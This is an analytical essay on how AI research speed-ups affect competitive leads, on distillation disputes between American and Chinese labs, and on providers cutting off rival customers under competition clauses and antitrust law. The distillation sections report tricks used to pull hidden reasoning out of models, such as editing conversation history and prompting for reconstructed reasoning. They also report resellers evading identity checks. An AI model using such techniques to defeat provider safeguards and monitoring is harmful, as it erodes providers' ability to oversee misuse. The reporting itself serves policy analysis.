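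The size of the speed-up matters for access. Suppose one company leads its rivals by three months of ordinary progress, meaning what a company achieves in that time without AI's help. If the best model makes research 1.5 times as fast, anyone using it makes 18 months of ordinary progress in a year.

Both numbers are plausible. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6 in early 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average, and that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the lead for long.

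If everyone has the best model, the leader and its rivals each advance 18 months during the year, and the lead stays at three months. If only the leader has it, the rivals advance 12 months and the lead grows to nine months. If the rivals can only use a weaker model that makes them 1.3 times as fast, they advance 15.6 months and the lead grows to 5.4 months.

| Who may use the best model | Leader's progress in a year | Rivals' progress in a year | Lead after a year |
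|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody, and no other AI helps | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Everyone | 18 months | 18 months | 3 months |
| Only the leader | 18 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Only the leader; rivals use a weaker model | 18 months | 15.6 months | 5.4 months |

The leader advances 18 months under every rule that lets it use its own model. If Anthropic is in front, a limit on customers, such as the one on Fable 5, therefore slows the companies behind it without slowing the frontier. That fits Anthropic's stated fear of speeding up careless developers, but it doesn't address the concern that the frontier itself is moving too fast.

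Restricting the best model has much less effect when rivals have a good substitute. A rival using the fallback model instead of no AI cuts the lead from 9 months to 5.4, and using the best model cuts it by only another 2.4. If a competitor sells a model that speeds up research 1.45 times, the restriction adds just 0.6 months to the lead over a year. Anthropic's limit would then be mostly an inconvenience. It would matter far more if every company with a top model adopted the same limit.

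METR's estimate gives larger numbers. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes research about 1.7 times as fast. A leader that kept such a model to itself would finish the year 11.6 months ahead. With Ord's figure of 1.4 times, it would finish 7.8 months ahead, even if AI accounts for the whole increase. Both results assume rivals have no AI help at all, which is unrealistic for any serious competitor in 2026.

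### Recursive self-improvement and the case for sharing

The example keeps the speed-up at 1.5 all year. In recursive self-improvement, each better model speeds up work on the next, so the speed-up keeps growing. Many people use the term only for AI that designs its successors without human help, which has not happened. METR found that AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to Rodriguez, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year.

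Suppose each company can use only its own models, and its pace depends only on how good they are. Rivals that start three months behind the leader then make the same progress three months later, so the gap stays at three months. But as the leader's pace rises, it gets more done in those three months. At twice the ordinary pace, its lead equals six months of ordinary progress, and at four times the pace, a year. A company could gain a very large advantage this way even if its rivals made no mistakes.

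With open access, rivals work as fast as the leader even though their own models are worse. The lead stays at three months of ordinary progress, which takes about three weeks at four times the ordinary pace. The more AI speeds up AI research, the more open access does to prevent one company from pulling away. People who fear concentration of power have good reason to care about access now, before the speedup gets large.

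People who fear a loss of control can draw the opposite conclusion. As Rodriguez notes, each faster round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build the next. A leader nine months ahead of rivals working at the ordinary pace could pause for nine months to make those checks before they caught up. With open access, a three-month lead would allow a pause of only two months, because the rivals would be working 1.5 times as fast.

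A long lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this probably used up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic has also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify the original date or the delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* points out that Amodei was publicly calling for a slowdown during the weeks in which METR found Anthropic improving its models at about twice the old pace.

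### Jeremy Howard's proposal

Howard's rule would require only the leading lab to stop using its top model for frontier research. The other labs would catch up, and he claimed that the frontier would not advance.

In the example, the leader now moves at the ordinary pace and its rivals at 1.5 times that pace. The rivals gain half a month of progress every month and close the three-month gap in six months, so Howard is right that they catch up. But the leader still has its researchers, chips and ideas, and it makes six months of ordinary progress in the meantime. The frontier moves at two-thirds of the speed it would have under open access.

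The next stage depends on how the rule treats a tie. If two companies are level, whichever edges ahead has to give up the best model until the other passes it. Each then spends about half its time at the ordinary pace and half at 1.5 times that pace, averaging 1.25 times. Over the whole year the frontier advances 13.5 months, compared with 18 if everyone uses the best model throughout. If many companies are level, only one has to go without the best model at any moment, and the frontier advances closer to 15 months.

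The leader might also use its previous model instead of giving up AI. If the older model makes research 1.3 times as fast, the rivals gain only a fifth of a month each month and need 15 months to catch up. In the first year, the frontier advances 15.6 months. The rule would have to cover every strong model the leader can use, including its competitors' models, to get anything like the result Howard wanted.

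A leader that abstained would also find other uses for its computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the chips assigned to training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI offset about 85% of the drop by moving chips to other models. Working on Astra is different from asking it for help with research, but a lab under Howard's rule would have the same reason to keep its chips in use.

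Even so, his rule would slow the frontier more than any of the limits on customers, and it would also reduce the leader's advantage. Its main difficulty is deciding which company leads. METR's study covered three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything the public had seen, and a company could avoid the rule by keeping such a model secret.

Anthropic has adopted a small version of the idea. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work may continue. If such a model arrives every three months, and each time the company spends two weeks using an older model that speeds up research by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.5, it loses about 11 days of ordinary progress a year. Howard's rule would set the leader back by months and would let others use the model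 in the meantime, which Anthropic's rule does not require.

Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. With new models every three months, a 90-day wait would keep all the labs one model behind. In the example, they would all work at 1.3 times the ordinary pace, and the frontier would advance 15.6 months a year. The wait would slow the whole field, but the lead would stay at three months because the wait applies to everyone.

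### What would upset the example

The example assumes that a model speeds up every company equally, which would not be true if some were short of computing power. METR saw no significant bottleneck for Anthropic over the next 12 months, although its view changed several times during the study and Anthropic redacted the analysis. But Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025, and few of the companies behind it can make a similar commitment. If a lack of chips cuts the rivals' speed-up from 1.5 to 1.2, the lead grows to 6.6 months in a year even though every company has the best model.

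Diminishing returns would favour the rivals. The leader has to find ideas that nobody has tried, while those behind it can often learn from its published work and finished products. Suppose the leader has used up the easy improvements and gets only 1.2 months of progress from each month's work with the best model, while its rivals still get 1.5. With open access, they would close a lead of three months' progress in ten months. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, so this may not happen soon. Returns could also diminish for the whole field at once, which would slow everyone and leave the lead roughly where it was.

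Secret methods would help the leader. If an unpublished training technique or an unreleased model makes its research 1.7 times as fast, while everyone else gets a speedup of 1.5 times from the public model, the lead grows to 5.4 months. The fallback produced the same lead in the earlier case, but here no customer is restricted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's study, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, part of Anthropic's speed comes from knowledge that its rivals would not get by using Claude.

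## Distillation: training a rival on another model's answers

A rival that asks Claude for help with research still has to build its own model. It can also train that model directly on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. American providers forbid this when the resulting model would compete with theirs, and since early 2026 they have accused Chinese companies of doing it on an enormous scale. Research help is most useful to companies with many chips, while distillation matters most to developers who are short of chips because it partly makes up for the shortage.

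### How distillation works

A developer that has collected the teacher's answers to, say, 100,000 programming problems usually throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student to make the remaining answers more probable. For one prompt and its answer, training tries to reduce this number, the loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and θ is the set of the student's weights. p_θ is the probability the student assigns to that token based on the prompt and all the earlier tokens, and Σ sums over the whole answer. A token that the student assigns a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, one at 50% adds 0.7, and one at 100% adds nothing. Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower the total over many answers.

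As Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the original distillation method, from 2015, trained the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, including the probabilities of words the teacher didn't output. Closed models' APIs don't reveal enough for that, so a rival has to learn from the text alone.

A teacher model's answers are much more useful for training when they include its written-out reasoning. If the answer to a maths problem is 42, the number alone gives the student model almost nothing to imitate, but a 2,000-token solution shows how the teacher divided up the problem, noticed a mistake and checked the result. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning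 by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation. Distillers therefore try to trick the models into revealing their reasoning.

Lambert hypothesizes that providers can't block these tricks completely without making their models less intelligent. Anthropic has kept trying to block them. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October the company stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a trick distillers had used to extract reasoning.

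A student trained on all this is still far from a frontier model. According to Lambert, this stage typically uses about a million prompts with good answers, and a model needs much more work before it performs like Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two strong Chinese models. Much of that work is reinforcement learning, or training on scored attempts at a task. The training corrects the student's own tendencies, so the student has to make the attempts itself and a lab can't take them from Claude. Generating them uses most of the computing power in reinforcement learning. A lab could pay to have Claude grade them, but Lambert thinks the best models cost too much and grade too unreliably for this to help much.

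The strongest model isn't always the best teacher either. Lambert reports that two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, had great difficulty switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller model often worked better. He expects distillation to help most when a lab enters a subject where it is far behind, such as advanced physics. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that frontier models' answers give a student model an efficient start on reasoning, but that Chinese labs would not slow down massively without them. Lambert trains open models himself, so he knows the method well, but he knows less about what Chinese labs do in private.

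### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and extract its capabilities.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, politically safe answers |
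| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also asked for harmless replacements for questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model.

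Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is fairly specific evidence about who was responsible, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic didn't publish the data.

How much the companies gained is much less certain. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, a model he worked on, used a comparable dataset of 20 billion tokens, so he thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect, and suspected that Anthropic listed the company first because Americans know its name.

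150 to 400 billion output tokens would cost about $4 million to $10 million at $25 per million, roughly the price of Claude Opus 4.8 in June. A company training frontier models can easily afford that, and it doesn't have to commit to years of chip rental. Few university groups could pay anything close to it.

None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. In a letter to the House of Representatives' committee on China, it reported signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" using new, disguised methods (Defense One, 2026). Newsday reports that David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said in 2025 that there was substantial evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models.

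### The US government's response

The White House supported the companies in a memorandum on 23 April 2026. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memo imposed no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the administration promised to share intelligence with American developers, work out good defences with them and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

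A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and those supplying them with fraudulent accounts, and would create a public list of offenders. Officials would then decide whether to put them on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts access to American technology. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill. Zhou found that no distillation case had led to an Entity List designation by mid-October.

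A second, milder bill, introduced on 22 October, would have the government's standards agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance against them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

The government's most specific accusation concerned Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it said the Americans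 had no evidence and were applying a double standard, since many US companies distil Chinese models.

Greenblatt's finding suggests that K3 learned from text written by Claude, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or how Moonshot got it. Datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning circulate openly online. Fable 5 came out only five weeks before K3, and Anthropic had to cut off all its customers for part of that time, so Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could still have collected Fable's answers and used some of them late in training. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers also saw little evidence for the accusation, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

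In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, but they could collect billions of tokens and still get most of their progress from their own training.

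Some of the advisory's dates also look wrong. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1's release early that year. Later updates to V3 might explain part of the discrepancy, but the stated period would still be wrong.

According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies recommend that providers secretly weaken their answers to suspected distillers. A provider could send them to a less capable model or limit how deeply the model reasons for them. Researchers had objected to this kind of secrecy when Anthropic tried it for AI development work in June. The warning signs include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage.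 An academic who opens an account and runs a benchmark all weekend would show both signs.

### Exclusion by ownership and the resale market

Anthropic had tried to shut out Chinese companies before it made the accusations. It did not offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and it also mentioned distillation.

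TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the ban as the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company and said it could affect hundreds of millions in revenue. A company willing to risk that much money probably cares about more than appearances, although it may also gain a lot from keeping competitors out.

The rule is easy to apply to an honest customer. A Singapore software firm with a Chinese majority owner loses access to Claude even if it has never trained a model, while a lab that buys access under false names may keep its access. The Decoder named Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect. If the September advisory is correct, Alibaba was distilling several Claude models in late 2025, after the rule took effect.

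Much of the evasion runs through resellers known in China as transfer stations. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes this market in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk. A developer in China changes one setting so that their software contacts the reseller's server abroad. The server passes each request to Anthropic from one of the reseller's accounts and returns the answer. The developer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Other businesses supply resellers with the accounts, foreign phone numbers and payment cards. If Anthropic bans one reseller, another can use the same suppliers.

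Resellers can charge as little as 10% of Anthropic's price. Some collect the free credit that comes with new accounts, or divide one $200 subscription among several customers. Others may buy accounts with stolen credit cards, and some sell a weaker model under a better one's name. Qian cites a German audit of 17 resellers in which access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% through Google's official API. A lab that buys its training data this way therefore risks using answers from a weaker model than the one it paid for.

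Resellers can also keep every prompt and answer that passes through their servers. Chinese developers told Qian that some resellers make their real profit from these logs, but she could not verify who sells or buys them. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations. A lab with such logs could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a request, and no account ban would affect it.

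Most of the customers come from outside the frontier labs, including professors, students, software engineers and hobbyists. Qian therefore thinks Anthropic and the White House are wrong to see the market as something Chinese labs created for distillation. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests, so some of the fraudulent accounts may have served ordinary users as well as labs.

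In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. According to Qian, resellers get around such checks by recruiting people in poorer countries to complete them in person. She points out that someone planning a biological attack could use the same resellers to avoid being identified, because the provider sees only the reseller's account. Country limits and identity checks thus help create a resale market that makes it harder for the provider to monitor misuse.

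### Theft, safeguards and the providers' own training data

Anthropic objects that distillation gives a competitor powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and money it would take to develop them. It also argues that the student model probably won't keep the teacher's safeguards, so capabilities useful for bioweapons or cyberattacks could spread without them. The danger grows if the competitor then publishes the student's weights.

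The argument about safeguards is plausible, because a student model can't copy Claude's classifiers from its answers, and answers to coding questions contain few refusals for it to learn from. But a lab that trained a model without distillation would also have to add its own safeguards. Distillation adds to the risk only to the extent that it makes the unprotected model more capable or available sooner. That difference may be modest if Lambert is right about how much work remains. Anthropic's February post included no test of a distilled model's safeguards.

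In June, Lambert complained in Interconnects that Anthropic's claims were "not transparent enough with the facts" to be fully believable, and that it had not explained why it couldn't prevent the behaviour. Just Security favours sanctions but acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular lab, and that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies that said they were the victims. The September advisory gave the accusations more official weight, but how much distillation affected the finished models is still mostly a matter of opinion.

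Critics also call the complaint hypocritical. Tom's Hardware notes that one could accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of training on pirated books and scraped web articles. Elon Musk made the same point about Anthropic's use of programmers' code, according to Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. But Musk was not neutral, because when asked in testimony whether his own company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he replied "Partly," as Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*.

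The charge of hypocrisy weakens Anthropic's claim to have been robbed, but not the argument about safeguards, which doesn't depend on whether Anthropic paid for every book. Lambert has little sympathy for providers if a Chinese lab pays for ordinary answers and trains on them, but he thinks they should be able to stop people from tricking a model into revealing reasoning it was meant to hide. He would call that trickery jailbreaking or abuse, because "distillation attack" makes a standard research method sound criminal.

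### Whom the bans stop

Academics and small developers who distil openly are the easiest to punish, since they publish their methods and sign up under their own names. Lambert says researchers used to worry about losing access to closed models, but providers have largely not enforced the competition clause against them. He fears that new laws would change this, while Chinese companies would carry on as before. His own Olmo models were trained on the outputs of both open and closed models.

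Careful American companies already get some of this knowledge indirectly. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 legally but could not have used GPT or Claude in the same way. If Moonshot distilled Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have reached an American start-up through a Chinese competitor. Sanctions could make even this indirect access risky. Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese lab's assets would raise hard questions for American companies whose products use its open models.

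The bans make distillation somewhat harder for well-funded firms, which have to manage thousands of accounts, risk buying a weaker model by mistake, and may lose access halfway through a project. But a large lab could still afford $4 million to $10 million worth of answers, even with considerable extra costs, so these obstacles are more likely to delay it than to stop it.

The investor Kevin Xu argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that permanently cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback, and that independent labs would suffer most. Big technology companies would be affected least because they have other data to use, such as ByteDance's videos. Xu has also suggested that allowing some distillation might benefit American labs, because rivals that depend on it may never learn to take the lead.

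Providers could do more to prevent distillation by withdrawing the API and offering their best models only inside their own products. That would also stop outside developers from building on those models. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will do this soon, because selling API access is too important to its business.

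## Providers that refuse service to competitors

Closing the API to everyone would cost a provider a large part of its business, but turning away a few competitors costs much less, and providers have written their contracts to allow this. Most known disputes involve programming tools, which providers sell in competition with some of their own customers.

### What the competition clause forbids

Anthropic's commercial terms for API customers forbid reverse-engineering Claude or using it to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. In 2025, OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API contained a similar ban. Anthropic's ban is broader because it covers competing products of any kind. For example, Anthropic sells Claude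 Code, so a start-up that builds its own coding agent on Claude is arguably in breach unless Anthropic has approved the product.

The terms for people with an ordinary Claude subscription were broader still in 2025. They banned developing anything that competes with Anthropic's services, and their examples included training any AI or machine-learning model. Read literally, they forbade a botanist from using Claude to help write a program that learns to identify trees from photographs of leaves. The more natural reading is that the example only illustrates the ban on competing, so the program would be allowed because it competes with nothing Anthropic sells. A cautious university lawyer might not want to rely on that reading. OpenAI's business terms were clearer about such cases, since they let customers train classifiers on its output as long as they did not share the classifiers.

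Big customers can avoid these problems by negotiating. OpenAI typically relies on custom contracts with large partners, according to its *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Everyone else accepts the standard terms, and Dinneen and Vagle (2026) note in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* that providers can usually change these on their own. A change in terms can therefore put a start-up in breach of its contract even if its product has stayed the same.

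### Anthropic cuts off Windsurf and OpenAI

In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool offered models from several companies, for $3 billion. According to *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models* (Blumberg, 2025), Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced on 3 June that Anthropic was withdrawing almost all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.x models, with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had already failed to get direct access to the newer Claude 4.

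Windsurf could still buy a little Claude capacity through other suppliers, but not enough to meet demand. It stopped offering the affected models directly to free and trial users, who could keep using them in Windsurf only by entering an API key from their own Anthropic account. It offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute and cut its price by a quarter.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reported to be buying Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. That would explain why Anthropic had to limit service to some customers, but not why it chose Windsurf, which said it had always been willing to pay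 for the capacity.

Anthropic had cut off Windsurf to keep Claude away from OpenAI, Windsurf's expected buyer, but OpenAI never bought the company. The talks reportedly collapsed because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft obliged it to share its technology, and OpenAI could not get an exception for Windsurf, as The Decoder later explained. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that Google then licensed Windsurf's technology for $2.4 billion and hired Mohan and other key staff, while another start-up, Cognition AI, bought what was left.

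Anthropic next refused service to OpenAI itself. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 1 August 2025. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of the terms. OpenAI replied that it used the API for standard benchmarking and to improve safety.

Both accounts may be true. WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and dangerous subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI can learn from such a comparison where its models are behind. An engineer who uses Claude Code to write GPT-5's software gets help building the model, which fits the clause's wording much better. Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety tests, but The Decoder notes that the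 company didn't clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify.

OpenAI called Anthropic's decision disappointing but let Anthropic keep using OpenAI's API. GPT-5 came out later that month, so the cut-off was too late to affect it much.

### OpenAI gives notice to Cursor and changes its mind

Cursor, a more popular programming tool than Windsurf, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. In June 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which had already absorbed his AI company xAI, announced that it would buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares (Shah and Kalia, 2026). It completed the purchase on 14 August. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then, including the forthcoming Astra.

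OpenAI said it was pulling its models from Cursor because it did not trust the new owner, SpaceX. It cited Twitter's breach of its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's testimony about xAI's distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX would behave. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule.

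Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". But he said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Developers could have kept using them in Cursor with their own API keys. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* adds that they could also have done so through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure.

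OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended the deadline when it arrived, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (The Standard, 2026) adds that the agreement contains stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

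| Customer | What the provider did | Notice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Anthropic withdrew nearly all direct access to Claude 3.x in June 2025 | Less than 5 days | OpenAI's purchase collapsed, and Google and Cognition divided up the company |
| OpenAI | Anthropic revoked its API access in August 2025 | Not reported | OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month |
| Cursor | OpenAI planned to stop supplying it on 12 November 2026 | 76 days | OpenAI extended access, then signed a new agreement on 2 December |

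OpenAI hasn't explained why it reversed its decision. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays some guesses from TechCrunch: OpenAI wants more revenue before it goes public, and SpaceX would like OpenAI to rent its data centres. Shortly after the August notice, IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interpreted the withdrawal as a competitive move that strengthened OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. If that was the main purpose, OpenAI gave up the advantage in December. If OpenAI was mainly worried about distillation, the new protections may have addressed the problem, and it could have used them from the start instead of refusing service. Nobody outside the two companies can tell which motive mattered more without the text of the agreement.

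Anthropic continued to support Cursor, a popular programming tool, after SpaceX bought it, although SpaceX trains competing models and the purchase resembled OpenAI's planned takeover of Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised Cursor more computing power for Claude and said he looked forward to working with it at SpaceX. Yet in January 2026 Anthropic had banned xAI's developers from Claude, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. By the time of Brown's promise, Anthropic was renting data-centre capacity from SpaceX, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic has not said that the rent influenced its decision, but cutting off Cursor would have offended a supplier it badly needed, whereas Windsurf had no comparable bargaining power.

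### When a company may turn a rival away

US law generally lets companies choose their customers. The Supreme Court stated this principle in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), with an exception for companies trying to create or keep a monopoly. Having a monopoly is legal, but the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids monopolists from excluding rivals by improper means. Courts only occasionally treat a refusal to sell as improper.

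The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen and had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The company ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, largely because it had given up profitable sales without a good business reason. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as close to the limit of what the law forbids. It also warned that forcing companies to share what they have built may discourage them from building it.

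Windsurf's case resembles Aspen's in one respect, which is that Anthropic ended an existing arrangement with a customer willing to pay. But if Anthropic was short of computing power, it could sell the same capacity to someone else and lose nothing. It also kept selling Claude to Windsurf's users through their own accounts. Most importantly, Anthropic had no monopoly. Windsurf could offer Gemini the same week, and The Decoder described the best models from different companies as very close in quality.

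A ruling on Facebook probably best indicates how an American court would treat an AI provider. In 2013 Facebook stopped Vine, Twitter's new video app, from using its interface to find a user's Facebook friends. The US government later sued Facebook over a series of such decisions. In 2021 a federal judge held that even a monopolist could generally have a policy of refusing access to competing apps. He left open whether cutting off an app that already had access might be illegal, but Facebook had done this too long ago for the government to get the order it wanted. A start-up that loses its access today would have an easier case than one that never had any, though it would still have to prove that the provider was a monopolist.

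The law does little more for a customer when its provider enters its market. Dinneen and Vagle examine providers that might learn from their customers' requests and then compete with those customers. They explain that using a monopoly in one market to compete in another is illegal only if there is a dangerous probability that the company will monopolise the second market too. Even if Anthropic had a monopoly on top models, it could therefore use its control of Claude to promote Claude Code, as long as it wasn't also close to monopolising programming tools.

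European law is stricter on powerful companies. It forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, and a company is dominant, roughly, if it has enough market power to act without much regard to competitors and customers. Courts generally presume that a company with more than half of a market is dominant. Under *Bronner*, a 1998 case about a newspaper that wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network, a dominant company must give a competitor access to a service if the competitor can't do business without it, refusal would probably eliminate all competition from that competitor, and the company has no objective justification for refusing.

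In February 2025 the EU's highest court relaxed this test for digital platforms. Google had refused to let an app for finding electric-car chargers run on Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court held that such a refusal can be an abuse of dominance even if the app could survive without the platform, provided the owner had built the platform for other companies to use as well. A provider's API seems to fit that description, since it exists to let other companies build on the model. A cut-off customer in Europe would still have to show that the provider is dominant, which is hard while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell strong models. The provider could also argue that the customer had broken its terms or was unsafe to supply.

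The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some of this difficulty by imposing duties in advance on large platforms designated by the European Commission. But the Commission left AI services off its list of regulated services. An ordinary competition case can take years, while Windsurf's future as an independent company was decided within weeks. Dinneen and Vagle warn that the remedy may come too late to matter.

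### Enforcing the clause in court

A provider can close an account without going to court, but it would have to sue to collect damages or to stop a competitor from selling a model trained in breach of its terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, AI and law scholars Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford doubt that such lawsuits would often succeed.

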